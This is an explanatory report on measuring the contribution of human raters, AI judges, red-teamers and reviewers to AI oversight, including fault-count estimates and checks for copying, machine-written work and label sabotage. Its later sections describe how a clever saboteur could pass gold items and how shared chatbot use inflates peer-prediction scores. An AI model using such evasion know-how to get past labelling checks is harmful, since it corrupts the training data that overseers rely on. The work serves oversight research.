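Even if an AI judge can replace one person well, two copies of it may be a bad replacement for two people. The copies have the same training, so an answer that misleads one will usually mislead the other. Changing the prompt or the random seed changes some verdicts but leaves most of the shared weaknesses.

Suppose a panel consists of an AI judge that is right 85% of the time and two people who are each right 75% of the time, all independently. Their majority vote is right on 88.1% of items. If the laboratory replaces one person with a second copy of the AI judge, the two copies always agree and so decide every vote. The panel's accuracy falls by 3.1 points to 85%, even though the copy is ten points more accurate than the person it replaced.

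A different AI judge with the same accuracy and fully independent errors would instead have raised the panel's accuracy to 91.4%. Most pairs of models probably fall in between. In this example, the second AI judge is a better choice than the person only if it duplicates the first judge's answers on less than about 51% of items and judges the rest independently. The two AI judges would then give the same answer on less than 87.5% of items, which a laboratory can check before it removes anyone.

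Published results suggest that extra votes from one model add little. When Omar and colleagues took a majority vote over one model's answers to three prompts, 41.3% of pairings passed, compared with 37.3% for the simplest prompt alone. Passing rates are only an indirect measure of shared errors. Calderon and colleagues also combined votes from different models, which did no better than one model with four worked examples in its prompt.

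### Sending people only the items that need them

A laboratory can use different replacements for different items. Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, while a person is right on 90% and 80%. If a tenth of the items are hard, the AI judge is right on 91% overall and the person on 89%, but using the person for only the hard items raises accuracy to 93.5%. If the laboratory still sends a tenth of the items to the person but only half of those are hard, accuracy is 92%, a point better than the AI judge alone.

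*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the comparisons that people need to label. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. Where the scores strongly contradict a label, the method reverses it automatically. People label the next most doubtful comparisons, and the researchers retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

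They tried the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. People labelled 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second:

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labelling | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of final model, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
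| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every item | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers, so the win rates don't establish that people would prefer them. Xu and colleagues think that targeted labelling beat full human labelling because their method also filters out noisy labels. The comparison with random items is therefore a better guide to the value of routing, although it may also include some benefit from the filtering.

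The way a laboratory uses human labels can matter as much as who provides them. Xu and colleagues repeated each human-labelled comparison four times in the training data and left out many doubtful AI labels. Five rounds of human labelling then raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%, compared with only 75.8% for the same amount of labelling without these two steps. Judged by the lower figure, the raters would have seemed to add almost nothing, even if their labels were just as good.

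With routing, people see mostly hard items, so a fair comparison uses the AI judge's accuracy on those same items. The laboratory can estimate that accuracy by having experts check a random sample of the items.

### A task where AI judges do badly

AI judges can be weak replacements even when the underlying models are very capable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Measured by agreement with these preferences, a researcher working alone therefore adds about 17 points over an AI replacement. The models' scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way, and almost all were within two standard deviations of chance.

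Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both ranked among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. So a laboratory can't rely on such tests to tell whether a model would be a good replacement.

The human baseline depends on how the researchers worked and which pairs Baig and colleagues kept. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussing them and dropping weak preferences raised agreement to 68%, and keeping mainly pairs with a clear difference in scores raised it to 77%. A researcher who judged an ordinary pair alone might therefore agree with colleagues far less than 77% of the time. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve either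 baseline.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If these were among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models' judgments depend too much on how directly each one answers it. This is uncertain with so few pairs, but a laboratory could reasonably use an AI judge to compare proposals on different questions and have people choose between proposals on the same question.

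### The cost of an extra correct label

Once a laboratory knows how much accuracy each candidate adds, it can compare the cost of each extra correct label. Suppose A and B have already labeled 10,000 items. D charges $2 per label and adds 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, so having D label all the items costs $20,000 and yields 320 extra correct labels, at $62.50 each. E charges $8 per label and adds 9.6 points, so the same work costs $80,000 and yields 960 extra correct labels, at $83.33 each.

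D costs less per extra correct label, but the better hire depends on how much a correct label is worth to the laboratory. Choosing E instead of D costs another $60,000 and produces another 640 correct labels, or $93.75 for each of those labels. E is the better choice if a correct label is worth more than that. At $90 per label, both raters are worth more than they cost, but D leaves a surplus of $8,800 and E leaves only $6,400.

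Now suppose the replacement is an AI judge that costs five cents per label and adds only two points, because it shares many of A's errors. The laboratory gets 200 extra correct labels for $500. Compared with the judge, D provides 120 more for an additional $19,500 and E provides 760 more for an additional $79,500, so E is now cheaper than D per extra correct label.

Whatever the baseline, the laboratory can cut these costs by about two-thirds. Under majority vote, a third label matters only when A and B disagree, which happens on 3,200 of the items. Waiting for their labels and sending only those items to the third rater gives exactly the same final labels:

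| Choice | Third label on every item | Third label only where A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| D instead of an empty seat | $62.50 | $20.00 |
| E instead of an empty seat | $83.33 | $26.67 |
| E instead of D | $93.75 | $30.00 |
| D instead of the AI judge | $162.50 | $52.00 |
| E instead of the AI judge | $104.61 | $33.47 |

These prices are correct only if D and E are as accurate on the disputed items as on the rest. Real disputes probably involve harder items, so the laboratory should measure each candidate's accuracy on a sample of them before deciding whom to pay.

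## Crediting red-teamers and reviewers for what they find

A second report of a fault mostly repeats what developers already know, unlike a second label on an item, which can settle a dispute between raters. Faults also differ enormously in importance. Suppose one fault wastes $1 of a user's time and occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations, while another does $100,000 of damage and occurs in one of every million. Over a million conversations, the common fault costs $1,000 and the rare one $100,000, or 100 times as much. If a laboratory paid for each report, it would mostly reward people for finding the common fault again.

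Researchers haven't settled on what to reward instead. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, note that red teaming has no standard definition of success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores automated systems on six measures: unique confirmed faults per unit of time, coverage of threat categories, severity, false reports, how reliably a fault recurs, and novelty. A laboratory can apply the same measures to people, but it first has to turn the reports into a list of faults.

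### From reports to faults

The accounting takes four steps:

1. **Confirm each report.** Someone other than the finder tries to reproduce the fault. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so one attempt isn't enough. If a fault appears on 20% of attempts, a single retry misses it 80% of the time, and ten retries all miss it 11% of the time.
2. **Group duplicates.** Reports of the same underlying fault become one entry, which keeps the names of everyone who found it.
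3. **Weight by severity.** The laboratory sets the scale before the exercise starts, and whoever applies it doesn't know who filed the report.
4. **Credit unique finds.** Each fault's weight goes to its finder or finders.

Grouping takes the most judgment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes several rules. A laboratory can use a fixed list of fault types, compare descriptions by similarity, or count a fault as new only if the fixes for earlier faults would not prevent it. The last rule comes closest to what developers need and gives people less reason to split one fault into many reports, but someone has to predict what each fix will prevent.

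Whether a reported fault is confirmed also depends on who judges it. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people red-team a language model in 8,360 conversations. When the target was hate speech about a demographic group, annotators from that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. A red-teamer whose reports went to annotators from the group would get about a fifth more confirmed faults for the same work. Those annotators may be the better judges, but a laboratory comparing red-teamers should have the same kind of people confirm everyone's reports.

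### First finder or every finder

Suppose K, L and M find four faults between them. The table lists the finders of each fault in the order in which they reported it:

| Fault | Severity weight | Finders, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | K, L, M |
| 2 | 1 | K, L |
| 3 | 4 | L, K |
| 4 | 10 | M |

The laboratory can give the whole weight to the first finder, divide it equally among all the finders, or credit only faults that nobody else found:

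| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| First finder takes all | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 2.83 | 2.83 | 10.33 |
| Found by nobody else | 0 | 0 | 10 |

M filed the fewest reports and comes first under all three rules. K and L found the same faults, but the first-finder rule gives L twice as much credit because L reported fault 3 before K did. If K was asleep in another time zone, the difference does not reflect skill.

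Equal shares are also exact Shapley values, because everyone who found a fault is equally likely to join first. The laboratory therefore doesn't need to sample joining orders. The last row contains leave-one-out values.

The first-finder rule encourages people to search where nobody has looked, but they will stop reporting duplicates, especially if they can see what others have filed. The laboratory needs duplicates to estimate how many faults remain. If everyone reported only new faults, every type would appear once, and the estimates below would be useless. A reasonable compromise is to hide open reports, pay most of the reward to the first finder, and pay a small fixed fee for an independent duplicate.

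### The chance that the next report is new

Suppose a team has filed 200 confirmed reports covering 80 fault types. Of these types, 30 appear once and 15 appear twice. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report describes a new type is

types seen once / number of reports = 30 / 200 = 15%

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during wartime code-breaking. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, relay Good's explanation of why it works. If report 201 describes a new type, that type appears exactly once among the 201 reports. The order of the reports doesn't matter, so the last one is as likely as any other to describe a type that appears once. About 15% of reports do, so report 201 has about a 15% chance of describing a new type.

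With 200 reports, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) holds for any mix of common and rare types, but it allows an error of 36 points either way at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to 5 points would take more than 10,000 reports.

A laboratory that checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound that remains valid however often the laboratory checks it. The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the laboratory bets that the chance of a new failure has fallen below 10%, starting with a stake of 1. Each test session without a new failure multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier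 is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the stake has no tendency to grow. The laboratory stops when the stake reaches 20, which would happen at most 5% of the time while the chance was still 10% or more. An initial run of 62 sessions without a new failure would be enough.

The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points. It took an average of about 3,045 records of real coding sessions with AI agents to establish that the chance was below 10%. Human red-teamers may take far longer than an automated system to produce that many conversations.

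### How many fault types remain

A *Chao estimate* uses the types seen once and twice to put an approximate lower limit on the total:

80 + (199 / 200) × 30² / (2 × 15) ≈ 110

To see why, suppose all the rarer types are equally easy to find and each gets λ reports on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the number of types seen once should be λ times the number unseen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 30 types were seen once and 15 were seen twice, so λ/2 = 15/30 and λ = 1. There should therefore be about as many unseen types as types seen once, or 30.

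The types that are hardest to find are the most likely to be missing, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple estimates of this kind tend to be too low when types vary in frequency and the sample is small.

Careless grouping can push the estimate in the other direction. Chiu and Chao describe how DNA sequencing errors create false species, most of which appear only once. Unmerged duplicates have the same effect. If ten of the team's 30 one-off types were duplicates of common faults, the correct counts would be 70 types, with 20 seen once. The Good-Turing estimate would fall from 15% to 10%, and the Chao estimate from 110 types to 83.

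Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods from ecology to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The same approach can predict how many new types further testing will find. With the team's numbers, *m* more reports should reveal about

30 × (1 − 0.995^*m*)

new types. That is about 3 for the next 20 reports and 19 for the next 200, and ecologists usually advise against predicting further than this doubling of the sample. The formula provides a baseline for a new red-teamer. Someone who joins now and files 20 typical reports should add about three new types, whereas people who joined at the start found new types far more easily. If the newcomer adds seven, they have probably found an area that the others neglected.

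Two people's lists can provide another estimate. If K finds 40 faults, L finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then L found half of K's faults. If L also found half of all faults, the total is 60, and the two have missed ten. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies this method, *capture-recapture*, to AI agents' activity logs and cites an earlier use on security audits by language models. The estimate is too low when both people find the same easy faults. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 easy faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each person would find 35 faults, with 18.5 in common, and the method would estimate a total of about 66 instead of 100.

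### What happens when a laboratory steers the search

The Good-Turing and Chao estimates assume that each report is an independent draw and that the chance of finding each type stays constant. But red-teamers follow up promising leads, and managers redirect their work. Suppose a manager asks the team to explore the most common faults more thoroughly, and the next 200 reports all describe those faults. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 15% to 30 / 400 = 7.5%, although the team has not searched any new areas. The Chao estimate stays at 110.

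Steering can also make an estimate understate what further testing will find. Böhme tested a program that generates inputs automatically and builds on those that reveal something new. After ten minutes, it had run 70.5% of the code in an image library. It was predicted to reach 71.7% by 15 minutes but reached 83.3%. The predictions became much more accurate over longer runs, but a red team's few hundred reports are closer to the first ten minutes.

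Li and colleagues show how to correct for steering when the laboratory knows the odds of each assignment. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of real use but 50% of the tests. A new fault in a medical test then counts as 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and one in any other test counts as 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The odds are unknown when people choose topics by following a hunch, so the laboratory should assign some test topics at random and base its estimates on those tests.

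Even a perfect correction covers only faults that the testers are able to find. Böhme compares this to a fishing net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed invisible until after release. The estimates also ignore severity. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from faults that are too rare to detect but could be arbitrarily damaging.

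### Redundancy and coverage in practice

Weidinger and colleagues tried to keep red-teamers from concentrating on familiar faults. They gave each one randomly generated instructions, which could specify the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and the demographic group to target. They then sorted samples of these conversations into 20 themes, along with two earlier red-teaming datasets that used more open instructions and a set of conversations that real users had flagged as bad.

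The theme counts don't support the abstract's claim of improved coverage. The three most common themes made up 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% and 42–43% of the earlier datasets. The instructions did direct people toward the intended subjects, such as racism, gender bias and medicine, which is useful for a laboratory that wants to test a particular area.

Red-teamers in all three efforts largely missed what users complained about most. Two themes (advice, and software or image analysis) accounted for 44% of the flagged conversations but at most 1.3% of each red-teaming dataset. This is partly because STAR focused on social harms and did not let red-teamers upload files. Still, someone who found faults in those two areas would probably have added more than another person testing for racism.

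Instructions can also affect how many faults someone finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises in 45 versions. AI agents followed them in 22,500 attempts to elicit harmful answers from five language models, and another AI model judged the results:

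| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Each original set of instructions either had examples or didn't, so these differences may come from other features of the five exercises. Feffer and colleagues did directly vary the type of harm that the instructions named. A typical change in harm type multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%. This effect was nearly as large as that of a typical change in the model under attack, which multiplied the odds by 1.31.

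People may respond to instructions differently from AI agents, but if they respond at all similarly, a red-teamer with a helpful brief could look better than an equally skilled colleague. A laboratory should randomize the briefs and compare people who had the same one, though this leaves less data for each comparison, and the data are already limited. The STAR red-teamers averaged 37 conversations each, and a 40% success rate over that many conversations would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

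### What people add to automated testing

Zhang and colleagues argue that automated testing can't fully replace people when harm depends on local context, as it often does with misinformation or bias. Their article draws on experience with content moderation and doesn't measure what each approach finds. A laboratory can test the claim by running an automated system and a human team separately on the same model, then comparing the problems each one finds.

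The same lists show what each person adds beyond the automated baseline. Suppose K finds 12 fault types, nine of which the automated system also finds, and L finds eight, two of which the system also finds. If the faults are equally severe and K and L find none in common, K adds three types and L adds six. The laboratory should repeat the comparison when the automated system improves, because L's lead may disappear.

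### Corrections minus false alarms

A reviewer's value comes from changing other people's decisions. For decisions with two possible answers, it is

wrong decisions corrected − right decisions overturned

Suppose raters and an AI checker have already processed 1,000 items, leaving 100 wrong labels and 900 right ones. Three reviewers each check the full set separately:

| Reviewer | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels overturned | Net value | Share of changes that were right |
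|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 60 | 18 | 42 | 77% |
| V | 75 | 45 | 30 | 63% |
| W | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

V corrects the most labels but adds less than U, because V also spoils more. This ranking depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving an unsafe answer marked safe is five times as bad as the opposite mistake, and all the labels that were wrong before review are of this kind, U adds 5 × 60 − 18 = 282 and V adds 5 × 75 − 45 = 330.

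A reviewer's value also depends on how accurate the labels were before review. Suppose better raters leave only 20 wrong labels among the 1,000, and U still corrects 60% of wrong labels and overturns 2% of right ones. U then corrects 12 labels and overturns about 20 right ones, making the labels slightly worse overall. U helps only when more than 3.2% of the incoming labels are wrong, and V only when more than 6.3% are. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, so the laboratory should measure reviewers on items that have already been through all the earlier checks, and repeat the measurement when those checks change.

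### The errors nobody flagged

Laboratories often check only the labels that a reviewer changed. These checks are enough to fill in the last column of the table, where W looks perfect, but they can't show that W missed 90 of the 100 errors. Scoring reviewers this way encourages them to change only the most obvious mistakes.

The data that Li and colleagues used have a similar gap. An AI judge had scored about 5,000 coding sessions for overall success, and the researchers searched for specific failures only in the 1,033 that scored below 70. They counted the rest as free of failures. This is fine for testing a statistical method, but a laboratory that did the same would underestimate its failure rate if any of the unsearched sessions contained a failure.

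Random audits can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses. U leaves 922 labels unchanged, of which 40 are wrong. If an expert checks a random 100 of those 922 and finds four errors, the estimate is 922 × 4% ≈ 37 missed errors, with a standard error of about 18. This is precise enough to distinguish U from W but not from V, who misses 25.

An audit can also focus on doubtful items, provided every item has some chance of selection and the laboratory records that chance. An error found in an item with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten errors, and one found in an item with a 50% chance counts as two. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, combining an AI judge with random audits cut the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but required running 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. This approach therefore makes sense when experts' time is much more expensive than running the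 model.

Planted errors take less work to score, because the laboratory already knows the answers. If reviewer U catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The laboratory also needs to include labels that it knows are right, since a reviewer who changed every label would catch every planted error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they are better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many natural errors reviewers miss.

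### Separating skill from strictness

U and V may be equally skilled even though they differ in both columns of the table. Suppose a reviewer judges how likely each label is to be wrong and changes it if that likelihood seems high enough. A stricter reviewer changes labels at a lower likelihood, and so corrects more errors but also raises more false alarms. A more skilled reviewer is better at telling wrong labels from right ones, and so can correct more errors without raising more false alarms.

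If the impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong labels, skill is the distance between the two averages:

skill = Φ⁻¹(share of wrong labels corrected) − Φ⁻¹(share of right labels overturned)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. U corrects 60% of wrong labels and overturns 2% of right ones, for a skill of 0.253 + 2.054 = 2.31. V corrects 75% and overturns 5%, for a skill of 0.674 + 1.645 = 2.32. They are almost equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but V is stricter. A reviewer who corrected 75% and overturned only 2% would have a skill of 2.73.

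The laboratory can ask V to change a label only when V is more certain, which should bring V's results close to U's, but it would have to train or replace a reviewer with low skill. The best level of strictness also varies with the work. If 200 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, V's net value would be 110 and U's 104, so V's stricter approach would be slightly better.

These comparisons require random assignment, because a reviewer who gets worse labels will change more of them. The same logic applies to radiologists. If scans are assigned at random, a radiologist who differs from colleagues only in having a lower threshold for calling a scan abnormal should miss fewer cases of disease. A radiologist who calls more scans abnormal and also misses more disease must be less skilled, because a lower threshold alone can't explain both.

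A laboratory can apply this test with only a count of changes and a random audit of unchanged labels. Suppose reviewer Y changes 120 of the 1,000 labels, the same number as V, but misses 45 errors. U changes only 78 labels and misses 40 errors, so Y is less skilled than U. Since the labels contain 100 errors, Y corrected 55 and overturned 65 right labels, for a net value of −10. By contrast, McManus and colleagues had no answer key for the clinical examiners they studied, so they could use paired marks to compare the examiners' harshness but not their accuracy.

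As with raters, detecting small differences between reviewers requires checking many items. If U and V each review a separate set of 1,000 items and an expert checks every one, the 12-point difference in their net value has a standard error of about 14. The laboratory would need about 10,600 checked items per reviewer for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

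## Finding copied, careless, machine-written and hostile input

The scores in earlier sections mean most when overseers do their own work and try to get it right, but some do neither. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

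An older case involves Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google. In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported, based on Scale's internal documents, that contributors to a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024 (Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). Many still got paid, and some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former contributor told Inc. that Scale had no authentication at first (*AI Management*, 2025). A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since the documents concern what contributors sent to Scale and the denial concerns what Scale sent to Google.

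Employers also accuse the wrong people. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found spreadsheets in which Scale had labelled some contractors as "cheating", and other files naming contractors the company had "mistakenly banned".

### Five checks and the honest people who fail them

Gold items are a good first check because they catch both random clicking and crude sabotage. On 20 gold items with two options each, a random clicker gets about ten right, and someone who always picks the worse answer gets almost none. An honest rater can also do badly if they misread the instructions or the trusted answer is wrong. Gold items are much less useful for catching chatbot answers, because they need clear answers and a chatbot usually gets clear items right.

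Showing raters the same comparison twice without telling them catches random clicking, even when a rater's tastes differ from everyone else's. But honest raters also change their minds on close calls. The people who compared the same chatbot answers three days apart did so on about a third of pairs. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's verdict will pass the check whenever the chatbot gives the same verdict twice.

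Timing can reveal people who don't read the items. Two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after 20 seconds has probably skipped most of the text. But an expert may choose quickly after finding a serious error in the first line, and other honest raters hurry because they think they have to. According to Fortune (2023), contractors who worked on Google's Bard chatbot said that an automated system flagged them for exceeding time targets, though Google disputed this. Cheats can also hide their haste by leaving the page open. Some employers collect more than timestamps. Katya, the former journalist in 凤凰网's account, had to install monitoring software to work for Mercor.

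Unusually high agreement between two accounts may mean that one is copying the other. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items with two options, so they would be very unlikely to agree on 95 out of 100 by chance. But a laboratory with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, and if every pair shared 100 items, the closest pair would typically agree on about 88 by chance. Honest raters also agree closely on easy items.

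Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. On expert-checked items, the two independent raters would both be wrong 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a rater and a copier. Honest people who misread the same instruction also share mistakes, but they should stop once the laboratory clarifies it. The laboratory can also show each account the answers in a different order, so that people who send each other notes such as "left, left, right" choose different answers.

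The last check compares a rater's labels with those of popular AI models. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of items. An honest rater whose errors are independent of the chatbot's agrees with it on 58% of items if the rater is 60% accurate, and on 86% if the rater is 95% accurate. Overall agreement therefore makes the most accurate honest raters the easiest to mistake for copiers. Items that the chatbot gets wrong distinguish the two better. On 20 such items, the 95% accurate rater would give the chatbot's wrong answer about once, while a copier would give it nearly every time. The laboratory should choose items that the chatbot gets wrong but careful people usually get right, and replace them when new models come out.

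None of these checks needs written text. When raters also write explanations, reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, according to Cox, though an honest person may write that way too. An internal document bars reviewers from using AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable, whereas managers at Scale encouraged using one called ZeroGPT.

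### Why one failed check is not enough

The same OpenAI project document advises reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and arithmetic supports this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters cheat, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest raters. It flags 40 cheats and about 48 honest raters, so most of the people it flags are honest. If a second check has the same error rates and errs independently, about 32 cheats and two honest raters fail both.

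The innocent reasons for failing one check need to differ from those for failing the other. A fast expert who agrees with a chatbot because both are right will fail both the timing check and the AI comparison, so adding the second check would do little to protect that person.

Reviewers also may not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. This is sensible, but it means an honest contractor cannot answer the accusation. A laboratory could instead watch the contractor label some new items, which would provide evidence without revealing the original clues.

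### How much harm one saboteur can do

The contractor who picked the worst answers doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. This may be right in a large pool with one label per item. If one of 100 equally busy raters always picks the worse answer, 1% of the labels are wrong. If the harm is proportional, Wu's label-swapping results suggest that this would lower reward model accuracy by about 0.09 percentage points.

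The damage is much greater on a small panel. Suppose a saboteur who answers 90% of items wrongly joins raters A and B, who are each right 80% of the time. The saboteur's marginal value is 0.32 × (0.1 − 0.5), or −12.8 percentage points, unless the laboratory uses a model such as GLAD, which in effect reverses a reliably wrong rater's labels.

A cleverer saboteur would label clear items correctly and reverse only the close ones, where wrong labels did the most damage in Wu's experiments. This person would pass gold items and hidden repeats and look much like an honest rater with unusual views. The laboratory would need many expert checks of close pairs to be confident, because experts often disagree about them too.

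### What happens when pay depends on the checks

To test their advice that gold items should look like ordinary work, Liu, Cai and colleagues ran an experiment with 90 annotators from Prolific, an online research platform. In each of nine tasks, annotators chose the safer of two AI answers. Two of the tasks were gold, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the annotators saw gold items that looked like ordinary ones, while the other half saw the same items with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

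| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other items, passed both gold | Accuracy on other items, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking items separated careful from careless people better, though the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, because raters who can recognise gold items can save their effort for them. But each person answered only seven other items, and even if each group had split evenly between passing and failing, the 4.1-point difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made people more careful, because everyone could earn it.

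Two gold items are too few to judge an individual, since someone clicking at random would get both right 25% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred. They also cite research showing that annotators can work together to identify gold items and so defeat them.

The form of the payment can also affect how careful raters are. Suppose a laboratory pays a bonus to anyone who gives matching labels on at least 80 of 100 hidden repeats. A rater who matches 90% of the time almost always gets the bonus, but one who matches 86% of the time still gets it about 96% of the time and so has little reason to be more careful. If the laboratory requires 320 matches on 400 repeats, luck matters less and raters can aim closer to the threshold. Someone who matches only 83% of the time would get the bonus about 95% of the time.

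Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how much less a laboratory gains under each payment scheme than it would if it could observe a rater's care directly. With *n* checks, this shortfall is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a pass-or-fail bonus and to 1/*n* when pay rises steadily with the share of matches. Going from 100 to 400 checks would reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under steadily rising pay. These results assume that raters dislike uncertain income. If raters cared only about their average pay, the right rate of increase would eliminate the shortfall with any number of checks.

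The shortfall also depends on how much each check reveals. For a rater who judges a share *η* of items carefully, the information in one check is

*c*² / (1 − *c*²*η*²)

where *c* measures how clearly the check separates careful work from coin-flipping. For repeats, *c* is 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is twice the probability that a careful rater's second answer differs from the first. With *δ* = 0.2 and *η* = 0.9, a repeat provides 1.33 units of information. If the population, including experts, splits 70–30 on every item, *c* for an expert check is only 0.16. The laboratory would then need about 51 expert checks to match one repeat. On very clear items, where people split 98–2, an expert check provides about twice as much information as a repeat.

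Repeating items can't catch a rater who always chooses the longer answer, so a laboratory that pays for consistency should include some gold items in which the longer answer is worse.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't require trusted answers. Paying for simple agreement would encourage raters to give the most common answer. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic, and raters H and J judge them independently with 90% accuracy. They agree on 82% of comments. If H stops reading and marks everything "not toxic", H agrees with J on 86% and earns more.

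A version called correlated agreement corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. For yes-or-no questions on which honest raters tend to agree, the score is

agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

When H and J both work honestly, each marks 14% of comments as toxic. H's label for one comment would match J's label for an unrelated comment 75.9% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²). Their labels for the same comment match 82% of the time, so their score is 82 − 75.9 = 6.1 points. If H marks everything "not toxic", H matches J 86% of the time on both the same comment and unrelated ones, so the score is zero.

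This version fails when raters use the same chatbot. Suppose H and J both paste in labels from a chatbot that is also 90% accurate and marks 14% of comments as toxic. They agree on every comment but on only 75.9% of unrelated pairs, so their score rises to 24.1 points, about four times their honest score. The method detects that their answers are related, but not that the chatbot is the reason.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by using AI labels that the laboratory generates itself:

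1. Label the items with an AI model.
2. Compare two raters' agreement on the same item with their agreement on different items that have the same AI label.
3. Average the results over the AI labels, giving more weight to common ones.

If H and J copy the chatbot, they always agree on items with the same AI label, even when the items are different. Subtracting one kind of agreement from the other leaves zero. Honest raters still score above zero, because they agree about which of the AI's labels are wrong. The following table assumes that the laboratory's AI labels match the chatbot's exactly and that the chatbot's errors are independent of the raters':

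| H and J | Agreement, same item | Agreement, different items | Simple score | Score after AI correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 82% | 75.9% | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| H marks everything "not toxic", J honest | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0 |
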